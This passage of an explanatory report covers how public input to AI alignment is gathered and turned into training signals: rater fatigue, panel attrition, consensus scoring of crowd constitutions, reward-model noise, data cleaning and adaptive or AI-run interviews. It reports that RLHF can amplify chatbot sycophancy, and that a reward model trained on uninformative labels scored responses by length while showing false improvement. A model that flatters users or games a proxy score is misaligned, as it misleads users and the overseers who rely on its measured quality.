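Two people might both consider six features in the first session and only years of life in the fifth, one because they are bored and the other because they have concluded that nothing else should count. Their choices could be identical no matter how many sessions they completed, in which case no analysis of those choices could tell the two people apart.

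Tiredness would be the more likely cause of the change if people used fewer features towards the end of each session and more again at the start of the next. But a shortcut that someone adopts when tired can become a habit, which would then look the same as a settled view.

Keswani and colleagues therefore call for data on people's reasons. An organiser could ask why someone chose a patient, or show them two of their answers that conflict and ask which one they stand by. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tried something similar with moral dilemmas and films. After some choices, people could correct the system's guess about how much they cared about a feature, and they later saw predictions from a model fitted to their answers. When people choose between kidney patients, the organiser could state the rule they appear to follow: "You seem to choose whoever gains the most years, whatever else is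 true." Someone who had stopped reading the other details about each patient might be embarrassed, while someone who had thought the rule through would probably agree.

People's explanations are not always reliable, as shown by the participants who justified choices they had never made. To depend less on explanations, the organiser could run an experiment that randomly gives some people 15 comparisons per session and others 60, then shows everyone the same test cases after a week's rest. If the people with long sessions went back to using more features after resting, they had probably been tired. If they kept to the simpler rule, and still defended it when shown a case where it gave an uncomfortable result, their later answers would be better evidence of what they value.

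Collecting reasons takes more of people's time. Interviewees received at least $20 for a conversation that included three comparisons, nearly as much as survey participants received for 300 comparisons over five sessions. An organiser could keep this affordable by interviewing only a small random sample, or by asking for a reason only when someone contradicts an earlier answer. Until data on people's reasons exist, a developer could train one model on early answers and another on late ones, and examine the cases where the two models differ.

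### Who comes back

Any study of how people's answers change depends on those people returning, and return rates vary widely. Of the roughly 1,000 people in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, 685 returned for the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues. The last column of the table shows the share of people each study would have kept from one round to the next if that share had been constant.

| Study | Began | Completed everything | Returns needed | Share kept at each return |
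|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | 1,410 | 132 (9%) | 4 | 55% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, first experiment | 30 | 17 (57%) | 9 | 94% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second experiment | 82 | 29 (35%) | 9 | 89% |
| Hitzig and colleagues | About 1,000 | 685 (about 69%) | 1 | 69% |

Keswani's figure is low partly because it excludes people who failed attention checks as well as those who left. Recruitment probably contributed to Boerstler's high figures, since the team admitted only people who had completed at least 50 tasks on Prolific, with approval ratings of at least 98 percent. Such people are reliable but unusually practised at surveys, so organisers who want the public's views may not want a panel made up of them.

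OpenAI's return rate may understate how many people were willing to return. The follow-up used 140 prompts, and returning participants saw only those they had rated before. If the original prompts were assigned at random, someone who had completed 16 of them had about a 9 percent chance of having seen none of the 140, and so would have had nothing to rate.

Hitzig and colleagues also recruited 297 new people. The criteria written in the original exercise predicted the choices of returning and new participants about equally well, a little over 60 percent of the time. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the criteria also suit people who did not write them. It does not show whether the 300 or so people who did not return had different values. OpenAI could check by comparing the first-round rankings of those who returned with those of the people who did not.

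Because the follow-up used new responses, it did not measure response instability either. Repeating one prompt with its original four responses would have shown how often people reproduced their own rankings, and would have added a few minutes per person.

### What a standing panel gains and loses

An organiser can consult the same people repeatedly instead of recruiting a new sample each time. This would suit consultations about AI if opinion changes quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many of the ten teams it funded found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. Some of that change could have come from individuals wavering, or from different people answering on different days, and consulting the same people helps to distinguish these from a real shift in opinion.

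Suppose 600 of 1,000 people support a rule in March. By June, 60 of them have turned against it and 40 former opponents now support it, which leaves 580 supporters. Two surveys of different people would show only the two-point fall, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. A panel, which asks the same people twice, would also show that 100 people had changed their answers, and would cut the margin of error to about two points. If people were only wavering, about as many should switch each way, so the 60 to 40 split is some evidence of a real shift. Separate surveys would need about 4,900 people each to measure the change as precisely.

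Panel members also become familiar with the task. They need less time for instructions, and if the preference-formation account is right, their later answers reflect more settled views. But people who have judged hundreds of chatbot responses are no longer typical users. They may notice faults that most users would miss, or grow impatient with cautious wording that a newcomer would appreciate. This may suit an organiser who wants considered judgements, but it is a problem for one who wants to know how ordinary users will react.

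Attrition is the more serious problem because it can look like learning. Suppose a panel begins with 50 people who weigh two features and 50 who weigh six, an average of four. The second group finds the task more tiring, so only ten of them stay, compared with 40 of the first group. The average falls to 2.8 features even though nobody has changed how they decide. Some of the simplification that Keswani and colleagues found could have arisen this way, since only 132 of their 404 people completed the fifth session. Comparing each person's later answers with their own earlier ones avoids this error.

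Comparing each person's answers across rounds cannot recover the views of people who left. If each follow-up keeps 69 percent of the panel, as OpenAI's did, only about 23 percent will remain after four follow-ups. Organisers can limit the problem by replacing part of the panel every round and asking new and old members some of the same questions. They can also let people skip a round without leaving the panel, so that a busy month does not end someone's participation.

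## How flawed answers reach the trained model

An organiser has to turn people's answers into a form that a model can be trained on. In a crowd constitution, the organiser uses a formula to choose which statements become rules, so a few careless votes can remove a rule. With preference rankings, a statistical model converts people's choices into scores, and careless choices make the scores less accurate.

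### From votes to rules

Collective Constitutional AI selected its rules by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. Software first sorted the 1,002 participants into groups by how they had voted, which produced two groups. For each statement, it then estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two:

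score = probability of agreeing in group A × probability of agreeing in group B

Multiplying the groups' approval rates protects small groups. Suppose group A has 900 people, 95 percent of whom like a statement, and group B has 100 people, 30 percent of whom like it. Overall support is 88.5 percent, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285.

The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the formula doesn't set a cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using, then added the public's statements, highest score first, until those also contained 95 ideas. The lowest-scoring statement they included had a score of 0.723.

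These scores rested on few votes. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, so on average at most 139 people, or 14 percent, voted on each statement. The true average is probably lower, because some votes may have gone to statements that moderators later removed. If the two groups were equal in size, 139 votes would be about 70 from each. A statement that 90 percent of each group likes has a true score of 0.81, but with 70 votes per group, the measured score has a margin of error of about 0.09. Chance differences in who saw the statement could therefore lower its score to the cut-off, even if everyone voted carefully.

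Suppose a fifth of the votes on that statement are random choices among "agree", "disagree" and "pass". Measured agreement in each group falls to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 33.3 = 78.7 percent. The score falls to 0.787 × 0.787 = 0.62, well below 0.723, so the rule is dropped.

If a fifth of the votes on every statement were random, though, all the scores would fall together. The researchers would still have collected 95 ideas from the top of the list, with a lower cut-off and almost the same rules. Careless voting does damage when it affects some statements more than others, such as long ones or those people see late in a session. If only this statement had random votes, they would need to make up about 9 percent of its total to push it below the cut-off.

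Each vote from a small group also has more effect on the score. A group of 100 people would supply at most 14 votes on a typical statement. If 13 of the 14 agree, along with 90 percent of the larger group, the score is 0.84. If two of those 13 had clicked "disagree" by mistake, the score would be 0.71 and the rule would be excluded. Two mistakes among the larger group's 125 or so votes would barely change the score.

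Statements with few votes may have faced another disadvantage. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation of the score by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, suggests adding one to the count of agreements and two to the count of votes. This avoids dividing by zero and keeps a statement with a single vote from scoring 0 or 1. It also pulls the agreement rate for statements with few votes towards one half. If nine out of ten people in each of two groups agree, the adjusted score is (10 ÷ 12)² = 0.69, compared with 0.79 if 63 out of 70 agree. If Huang and colleagues made this adjustment, a popular idea submitted late could have missed the cut-off because few people had time to vote on it.

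### When the groups themselves are uncertain

The formula takes the opinion groups as given, but the software has to infer them from the same sparse votes. Polis fills in each missing vote with the statement's average, places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into clusters. Changing a few votes can move people between clusters and change the score of every statement.

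In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) tested how much missing votes matter, using two surveys from French presidential elections in which more than 2,500 voters marked every candidate they approved of. The researchers ranked the candidates by group-aware consensus, then hid some of the votes and ranked the candidates again. When fewer than half the votes were visible, the new ranking matched the original noticeably less well. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's software would produce, very sparse data gave rankings that tended to run opposite to the original. The median Polis dataset they examined had 15.5 percent of possible votes, about the same as Collective Constitutional AI.

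That comparison is too harsh on Collective Constitutional AI. The French surveys had 12 and 16 candidates, so a voter with 15 percent of their answers visible had expressed about two opinions, hardly enough to place anyone on a map. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast about 38 votes each. A better test would be to delete some of the published votes from that exercise at random, recalculate the groups and count how many rules change.

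The French data show that how people are grouped can affect rankings even when no votes are missing. In 2007 the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval of any candidate, 47 percent, and his supporters came from across the political spectrum. Group-aware consensus ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where the software had drawn the group boundaries. Blair and colleagues propose scores that average over many ways of dividing people, and these were much more robust to missing votes.

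### From rules to behaviour

A selected rule could still have little influence. Huang and colleagues turned each rule into an instruction for comparing two responses, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They gave every rule the same weight, whether it had scored 0.96 or had barely qualified. Some rules, such as one that favours the "more convenient" response, are so vague that it is hard to tell what they would change. A rule like this can still score well because the score is based on agreement, and few people would object to convenience.

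The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half of their concepts. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as disability, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. Replacing about half of the concepts made a measurable difference, but losing one rule among dozens would probably be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, so nobody can yet trace a careless vote to a changed response.

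### From rankings to scores

Reward models usually learn from rankings through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people should prefer one response to the other. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, then:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

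Equal scores give a win rate of 50 percent. The inverse formula converts a win rate *p* to a gap in scores: gap = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If 70 percent of people prefer A to B, A's score is 0.85 above B's. If 70 percent also prefer B to C, A's score is 1.69 above C's, and the model predicts that 84 percent would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them.

If a fifth of people click at random, the 70 percent becomes 66 percent and the gap falls by about 22 percent, from 0.85 to 0.66. The gap shrinks more when the preference is stronger.

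| True share preferring A | Share measured when a fifth click at random | True gap | Measured gap | Gap shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 31% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |

With this much random clicking, no response can win more than 90 percent of the time. The reward model would learn that people dislike help with forging documents, but not that they are almost unanimous about it.

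Wu measured the effect on two real reward models by reversing some of the labels in a public set of human preferences. Reversing 10 percent of labels is equivalent to a fifth of people clicking at random, because half of random clicks land on the right answer. At that level, the smaller model's accuracy in picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when Wu had reversed 16 percent of labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger.

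Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on which response scores higher, so a gap of 0.66 counts the same as a gap of 0.85. This also helps explain a reassuring result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised did nearly as well on two standard tests as models trained on clean data. Those tests also count correct choices, so they would miss much of the damage Wu found.

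With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about preferences. Wu used the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt, and its picks were no better than random ones when scored by a model trained on clean labels. Its own scores for the picked responses still rose as the number of responses increased, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. The scores also tracked response length more closely than before. A reward model seems to be able to score responses partly by length when the labels contain no information about quality.

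Wu also found that reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps did far more harm than reversing the 30 percent with the largest. People's answers are least stable on close pairs, but Wu reversed every one of them, while people who are merely unsure will still choose the better response about half the time. Errors as consistent as Wu's would require something to push many people the same way.

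### Errors that averaging does not remove

When people's errors are independent and have no common direction, they weaken the measured preference without reversing it. In the example, more participants would not restore the missing four points. They would give a more precise estimate, still about 66 percent for A, and A would still win. An error that many people share can change which response wins, and more participants then only make the wrong result look more certain.

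The difference grows when a developer trains a chatbot on the scores. Training rewards high scores but also penalises the chatbot for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, according to a formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap ÷ λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either response before training.

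- With careful raters, 70 percent of whom prefer A, it ends up giving A 99.98 percent of the time.
- If a fifth of the raters click at random, it gives A 99.87 percent of the time.
- If people are really split 50 to 50, but a shared error moves the measured split to 53 to 47, it gives A 77 percent of the time.

Random clicking took away four points but barely changed the chatbot, while a shared error added only three and gave it a habit that people never asked for. Real training does not reach this ideal, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect. With λ at 0.5, for example, the chatbot in the last case would give A 56 percent of the time.

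Some shared errors are already familiar. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful. Another is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that, to a first approximation, training makes sycophancy worse when responses that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than those that do not. If raters slightly favour being agreed with, the reward model can learn that preference and training can amplify it. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they considered. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase, but a developer has to notice the problem before applying it.

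### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that prolonged strain draws raters towards responses that validate feelings. If so, it would cause another error of this kind. If a fraction *f* of judgements come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of preferring the validating response by δ, the overall preference shifts by *f* × δ. For example, if strain affects a fifth of judgements and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by three points, the same as in the example above.

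If strain pushes most raters the same way, averaging their answers won't remove this shift, even if the raters never meet. A separate problem is that raters who share an office, a schedule and a run of upsetting prompts may give similar answers, which add less information than independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, would provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who rank chatbot responses, so the figure is only an illustration.

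The usual quality checks would help little. Comparing raters with one another to find those who disagree will not reveal a problem they share. Testing the reward model on judgements held back from training will not reveal it either if the same strained people made them.

In the paper's proposed audit, which has no results yet, a researcher would give a chatbot 200 prompts, 50 each about traumatic events, loneliness, neutral facts and situations where it is unclear whether to refuse or offer support. Software would then measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives for each piece of practical advice. The hypothesis predicts the pattern will be strong in responses about trauma and loneliness and weak in responses about neutral facts. According to the paper, a chatbot simply trained to be warm should be warm about everything.

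The predicted pattern could come from strain on raters or from deliberate design, since a company might well want its chatbot to be gentle with bereaved people and brisk about train times. The proposed pilot cannot determine the cause because it would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3, and GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged that model's new preference comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot would only check whether their measurements work. Testing the cause requires either an experiment that varies working conditions or records of what individual raters had seen and how their choices changed, which AI companies and their contractors do not publish.

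### Whose feedback trained the model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides direct evidence that differences between groups of raters reach a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

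| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues describe these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. The differences are statistically significant but small, given that each compares a model trained only on one group with a model trained only on the other. Recruitment problems are rarely that extreme. If the effect is proportional to the imbalance, a panel that should be half liberal but is 60 percent liberal would change emotional awareness by about 0.005.

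It is also unclear what a higher score means. Conservative and Black participants had given the same responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants had, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower. Perhaps they were satisfied with responses that GPT-4o-mini rated as cold. If so, the result partly measures whose idea of emotional awareness GPT-4o-mini's ratings match. Those ratings agreed with human experts' 85 percent of the time, but the experts' idea of emotional awareness may also be closer to one group's than another's.

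How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating, by 0.229 when they used the average rating for each response, by 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, and by 0.039 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since raters agreed completely on only about 15 percent of responses. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response and a majority vote leaves at most one. If two raters choose "agree" and a third chooses "strongly disagree", the average is "neutral", which reflects the objection, while the majority vote is "agree", which discards it.

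### What OpenAI removed

Organisers can also change the result when they clean the data. After OpenAI's 2025 exercise, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove participant-written criteria that seemed unusable. Some, such as "+1" and "I like this", did not follow the instructions. Others were too subjective, self-contradictory, unclear or barely related to the prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained, including the ready-made ones. The published account does not give the number removed.

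The researchers then made a short version by merging similar criteria and keeping up to four per prompt that had high average ratings and were compatible with one another. This cut the average from 15.4 criteria to about four. Hitzig and colleagues state that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For example, the full list for a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal includes one criterion to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user requests it. The short version omits both and keeps criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

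In the follow-up study, the full version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75 percent of pairs and the short version on 76 percent. This suggests that little was lost by that measure, but the combined ranking also favours dominant views. To learn whether the short version works as well for minorities, the researchers would have to test it separately on people whose criteria it dropped. So far they have used the criteria to evaluate models, and they advise caution about training on the scores.

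### Careless or inarticulate

The cleaning rightly removed "+1", but it also removed a criterion that told the model to "be neutral and take a position on one side". The participant who wrote it may have meant, sensibly, that the model should present both sides fairly and then reach a conclusion. Another participant asked for almost exactly that in clearer words, on universal basic income, and that criterion was kept.

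OpenAI did not require good writing, and the full version still has spelling mistakes and at least one barely grammatical criterion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that participants differ in how well they can express their wishes, and that language models have their own quirks when judging what is unclear. They reviewed some of the results by hand and published the full version so that others could check the short one. However, they made the full version after the cleaning, so outsiders cannot use it to see what the cleaning removed.

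Other projects risk the same confusion when they remove people instead of sentences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset for which auditors graded annotators' written reasons as high, medium or low quality. Annotators who kept scoring low were removed. Together with attention tests and other checks, this excluded more than 350 annotators. A short, clumsy reason may mean that the annotator did not read the responses, or that they read them closely but find writing difficult.

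Filters that look only at people's ratings, not their writing, have a different weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ones on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the careless participants, 19 of 123 in one and 40 of 207 in the other. The filters often removed people who sincerely disagreed with the majority. Most careless participants gave ratings much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the filters were better at catching random clicking. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of people, because beyond that point the average rating moved further from that of the genuine participants. The earlier checks may have misjudged some people, but the result is a good reason not to treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness.

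Repairing an answer is often better than deleting it. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators rewrote clumsy statements where they could, turning "Never sexually harass" into "The AI should never sexually harass users." Rewriting takes the organiser's time instead of the participant's, and it may change what the participant meant.

OpenAI could also check what kind of people its cleaning affected, because the participants who wrote criteria ranked responses too. If those whose criteria it removed ranked responses almost at random, the cleaning mostly removed careless work. If they agreed with other people's rankings about as often as the remaining participants did, many of them had probably done the task properly but written their criteria badly.

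## Getting reliable values from fewer questions

An organiser who still wants to ask people can save participants' time by asking fewer of them or asking each one less. Asking fewer people is simpler and often reduces accuracy only slightly.

### How many people to ask

In a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about 0.98 ÷ √*n*, so halving the error takes four times as many people.

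| People | Margin of error | Total time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.2 points | 63 hours |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 250 hours |
| 4,000 | 1.5 points | 1,000 hours |
| 16,000 | 0.8 points | 4,000 hours |

Going from 250 people to 1,000 takes about 190 more hours and removes three points of error. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 takes 3,000 more hours and removes less than one point, a difference that would affect few decisions about a chatbot.

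The formula covers only sampling error, which comes from chance in who is drawn. Suppose self-selection and careless answers, which a larger sample does not correct, push a result four points too high. The typical error, including sampling error, is then 4.3 points with 1,000 people and 4.1 with 4,000. An organiser would do better to spend a few of those extra 750 hours following up people who declined.

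The main reason to recruit more people is to measure the views of small groups. A sample of 1,000 contains about 50 people from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, and the margin of error for that group is 14 points. To reach 250, an organiser could enlarge the whole sample to 5,000, or recruit 200 more people from that group and give each of its members less weight in the overall result. The second option takes far less time in total, but all the extra work falls on the small group.

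### Choosing the next question

Adaptive questioning shortens the task for each person by choosing each question based on their earlier answers. Suppose an organiser wants to know the youngest age at which someone thinks a child should be able to use a chatbot without a parent's permission. The possible answers run from 11 to 18, and at the start all eight are equally likely.

Asking about a 14-year-old first divides the eight possibilities evenly. Asking about an 11-year-old first would be a poor choice, because seven of the eight lead to "no". If the person says no for a 14-year-old, the answer is 15, 16, 17 or 18. The organiser then asks about a 16-year-old, and a "yes" leaves 15 and 16. If the person then says no for a 15-year-old, the answer is 16. Three questions are enough because each one halves the possibilities, from eight to four to two to one. Working upwards from 11 a year at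 a time would take 4.4 questions on average, and up to seven.

Researchers measure this uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities amount to three bits, and a yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit on average. The question about the 14-year-old removes one bit, while the one about the 11-year-old removes 0.54. At each step, the software calculates how much uncertainty each candidate question would leave on average, weighting the possible answers by their likelihood, and picks the question that would leave the least.

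People misclick and misread, so a careful method never rules out any possibility completely. If one answer in ten is a mistake, a "no" for the 14-year-old lowers the probability of ages 11 through 14 from 12.5 percent each to 2.5 percent each, and raises ages 15 through 18 to 22.5 percent each. Later answers can make the lower ages more likely again. But three questions are no longer enough, because the chance that all three answers are right is only 73 percent. Checking them takes more questions, which reduces the saving.

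A long questionnaire can be shortened mainly because the answer to one question helps predict the answers to others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people who want detailed explanations from a chatbot often want worked examples too. The paper's system learns such links from complete sets of preferences, then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences. Its responses scored 80.8 percent for matching users' preferences, compared with 68.5 percent for a system that learned what to ask by trial and error, and it needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions.

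The users in that test were simulated. The learned links produced most of the improvement, while choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. This matters for burden because earlier participants have to answer all the questions before the software can learn the links that let later participants answer fewer.

### Tests with people and with their recorded answers

One of the best tests with real people concerned how hospitals should have allocated scarce beds to COVID-19 patients. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) had 193 crowdworkers choose between pairs of policies, described by outcomes such as the years of life saved and the chance of a bed at each age. Everyone answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, in either order, with three short puzzles in between to clear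 their memory. The software used each set of answers to recommend a policy, and the person then chose between the two recommendations.

The adaptive method chose the question that would allow the best recommendation even if the person's remaining, unknown preferences were the ones that recommendation suited least, rather than the question that would remove the most uncertainty. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose its policy, which is a real advantage, but 61, or about two in five, chose the policy from the random questions.

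People took 6.5 minutes on average to finish all 21 comparisons, including the puzzles. That left under 19 seconds to compare two policies with 14 figures each, so some people probably looked at only a few of the figures. Both methods asked ten questions, so the study shows that adaptive questions gave better recommendations for the same number of answers, but not how many questions an organiser could drop.

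Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, also measured effort. They gave 388 people five minutes to convey which online articles they like, what they consider a valid email address, or when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a paragraph, some labelled examples, and others answered questions from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. People rated answering GPT-4 as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and generally as less demanding when it asked yes-or-no questions or gave them examples to judge.

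Asking people questions also helped GPT-4 predict their later judgements, often more than reading paragraphs they had written about their views. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A question about a specific case can remind people of an exception they forget when they describe their views in general. On the question about the loaf of bread, however, the advantage over written paragraphs was too small to rule out chance. That was the only moral question in the study, so it was the closest to what AI developers need to ask.

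The largest reported reduction in questions comes from *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026). It used answers from 848 people in the United States and Britain to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. The software could choose from 131 questions and stopped when the best remaining one was expected to add much less information than the first. It used about eight questions on average and kept 94 percent of the improvement in prediction that came from using all of a person's answers. An older adaptive method kept at most 42 percent, probably because it places everyone on a single scale, while values vary along more than one.

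The 94 percent is a share of a small improvement. Even the full questionnaire made predictions only about three percentage points more accurate, and the new method's lead of 1.65 points over the older one was about half of that. On a second survey, about medicine, science and people's beliefs about the world, the software again stopped after about eight questions but kept only 62.5 percent of the improvement, so an organiser can't assume that eight questions will be enough for a new subject.

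Xu and colleagues also replayed answers that people had already given to the full survey. Nobody took the eight-question version itself, so its effect on effort is unknown, and people might answer differently without the other questions leading up to it. *BED-LLM* (2025), which has a language model choose questions by how much information they are expected to provide, also used 200 simulated people in its test of film preferences. These tests are useful for comparing methods cheaply, but simulations leave out the boredom that real respondents can feel.

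### Spending a limited budget of attention

Konya and colleagues treat the attention that participants can reasonably give as a budget. Someone with 15 minutes might spend four on instructions, three on background reading and three on writing a statement, which leaves five minutes, enough for 20 votes at 15 seconds each. Doubling the background reading might make the votes better informed, but it would cut their number to eight.

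An organiser can get more from the same budget by splitting the questions among participants. Suppose 1,000 people each vote on a random 40 of 200 statements. This saves each person 160 votes, or 40 minutes. Each statement still gets about 200 votes, with a margin of error of about seven points instead of the three it would have if everyone voted on every statement. To estimate overall support, the organiser can average the votes people cast, without guessing the missing ones.

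A small group loses much more precision. A group of 50 casts only about ten votes on each statement, which gives a margin of error of 31 points. Even if six of the ten votes support a statement, most of the group could still oppose it.

Organisers do need to fill in missing votes when they sort people into opinion groups, but using each statement's average, as Polis does, can hide a small group. Suppose 80 percent of a majority of 950 support a statement and only 20 percent of a minority of 50 do, so overall support is 77 percent. If each person has voted on a fifth of the statements, the minority's support after filling in the missing votes is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 77 = 66 percent. The minority will then appear closer to the majority on Polis's map of opinion than it is. The software may fail to identify it as a separate group, in which case a formula that protects each group would not protect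 the minority.

Remesh's method of predicting votes from similar people is usually better than using the average, but it works least well for people who have few others like them. Konya and colleagues suggest hiding some real votes and checking how accurately the software predicts them. The organiser should report that accuracy for each group, because a high overall figure can conceal poor accuracy for a small group. For example, a method that is right 90 percent of the time for 950 people and 50 percent of the time for the other 50 is right 88 percent of the time overall.

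Remesh shows statements at random by default, so participants give as much attention to hopeless statements as to close ones. Konya and colleagues propose asking for whichever votes would most improve the predictions. An organiser looking for widely shared rules could also stop showing a statement that only five of its first 50 voters liked. But those 50 voters would include only two or three people from a group that makes up 5 percent of participants, so a rule that matters mainly to that group could be dropped before most of its members had seen it. Requiring a minimum number of votes from each known group before dropping a statement would reduce this risk and take few extra votes.

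Organisers could also ask for a short reason with each vote. They would learn more from a reason than from "agree" alone, but reasons take longer to give, and Konya and colleagues leave open whether they provide more information per minute.

### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer can skip a question that someone has already answered in passing, but it may use the time to ask more questions instead of finishing sooner. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model about asking for help with their studies. The median interview lasted 28.9 minutes with the AI and 28.3 with a person, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers asked 14. Students interviewed by the AI gave shorter answers but wrote 65 percent more in total.

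Although the interviews were similar in length, those with the AI took more effort from students. Human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read each answer and write the next question, while the AI took three. Over a whole interview, students waited about nine minutes for a person and less than two for the AI. Subtracting these waits from the average interview lengths leaves about 18 minutes of reading and typing with a person and 29 with the AI. Some students may have found the quicker pace more engaging, but it gave them less time to rest or think.

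Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total, and nobody interviewed by a person did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, or that the AI's follow-up questions became repetitive. If awkwardness is the reason, the skips are partly good news, because people could avoid questions they disliked. The researchers were also partly responsible for the extra questions, because they set the limit on follow-ups, which seven of the AI's interviews reached. A lower limit might have shortened the interviews while keeping most of the content.

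Evidence is mixed on whether follow-up questions are worth the effort. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 43 of 66 respondents agreed that the AI stayed on topic, but only 13 agreed that its follow-up questions helped them give more detail. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) reports more specific and detailed answers on some measures but not others, and warns of a worse experience for people on phones.

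Organisers may also be tempted to ask too much when interviews are automated, because a long interview becomes cheap to run but still takes participants just as long. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI voice asked people 123 questions in about 30 minutes. Of those who finished, 86 percent described the experience as neutral or positive, but people who received a shorter survey were more often at ease with the AI.

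One remedy is to count the participant's effort as a cost. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, score an interview as follows:

score = α × planned topics covered + γ × new themes found − β × burden on the participant

The researcher chooses the weights α, γ and β. Burden can be a fixed amount per question or an estimate of mental load. The system simulates how the conversation might continue and favours directions with a higher expected score. It ends the interview when no topic remains to explore. With simulated interviewees, it covered more of the planned topics than earlier systems in fewer turns. The researcher still decides how much the participant's time is worth, but an organiser could hand part of that decision to the participant by asking at the start how many minutes they have.

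### Whether an AI interviewer leads people

An interviewer can influence people by suggesting examples, approving of some answers or summarising a view more neatly than the person expressed it. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing the later judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They found no shift, but with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, they could easily have missed a shift of ten points on a single question. They would also have missed influence that pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

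Sticking to a script removes some of the risk. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, found that none of three studies reported an interviewer inventing questions or answer choices. But an interview about values has to depart from a script to be useful. Summaries are a particular concern. In Wu's experiment, most people defended a choice they had never made, so people might also approve a summary of their values that is only roughly right.

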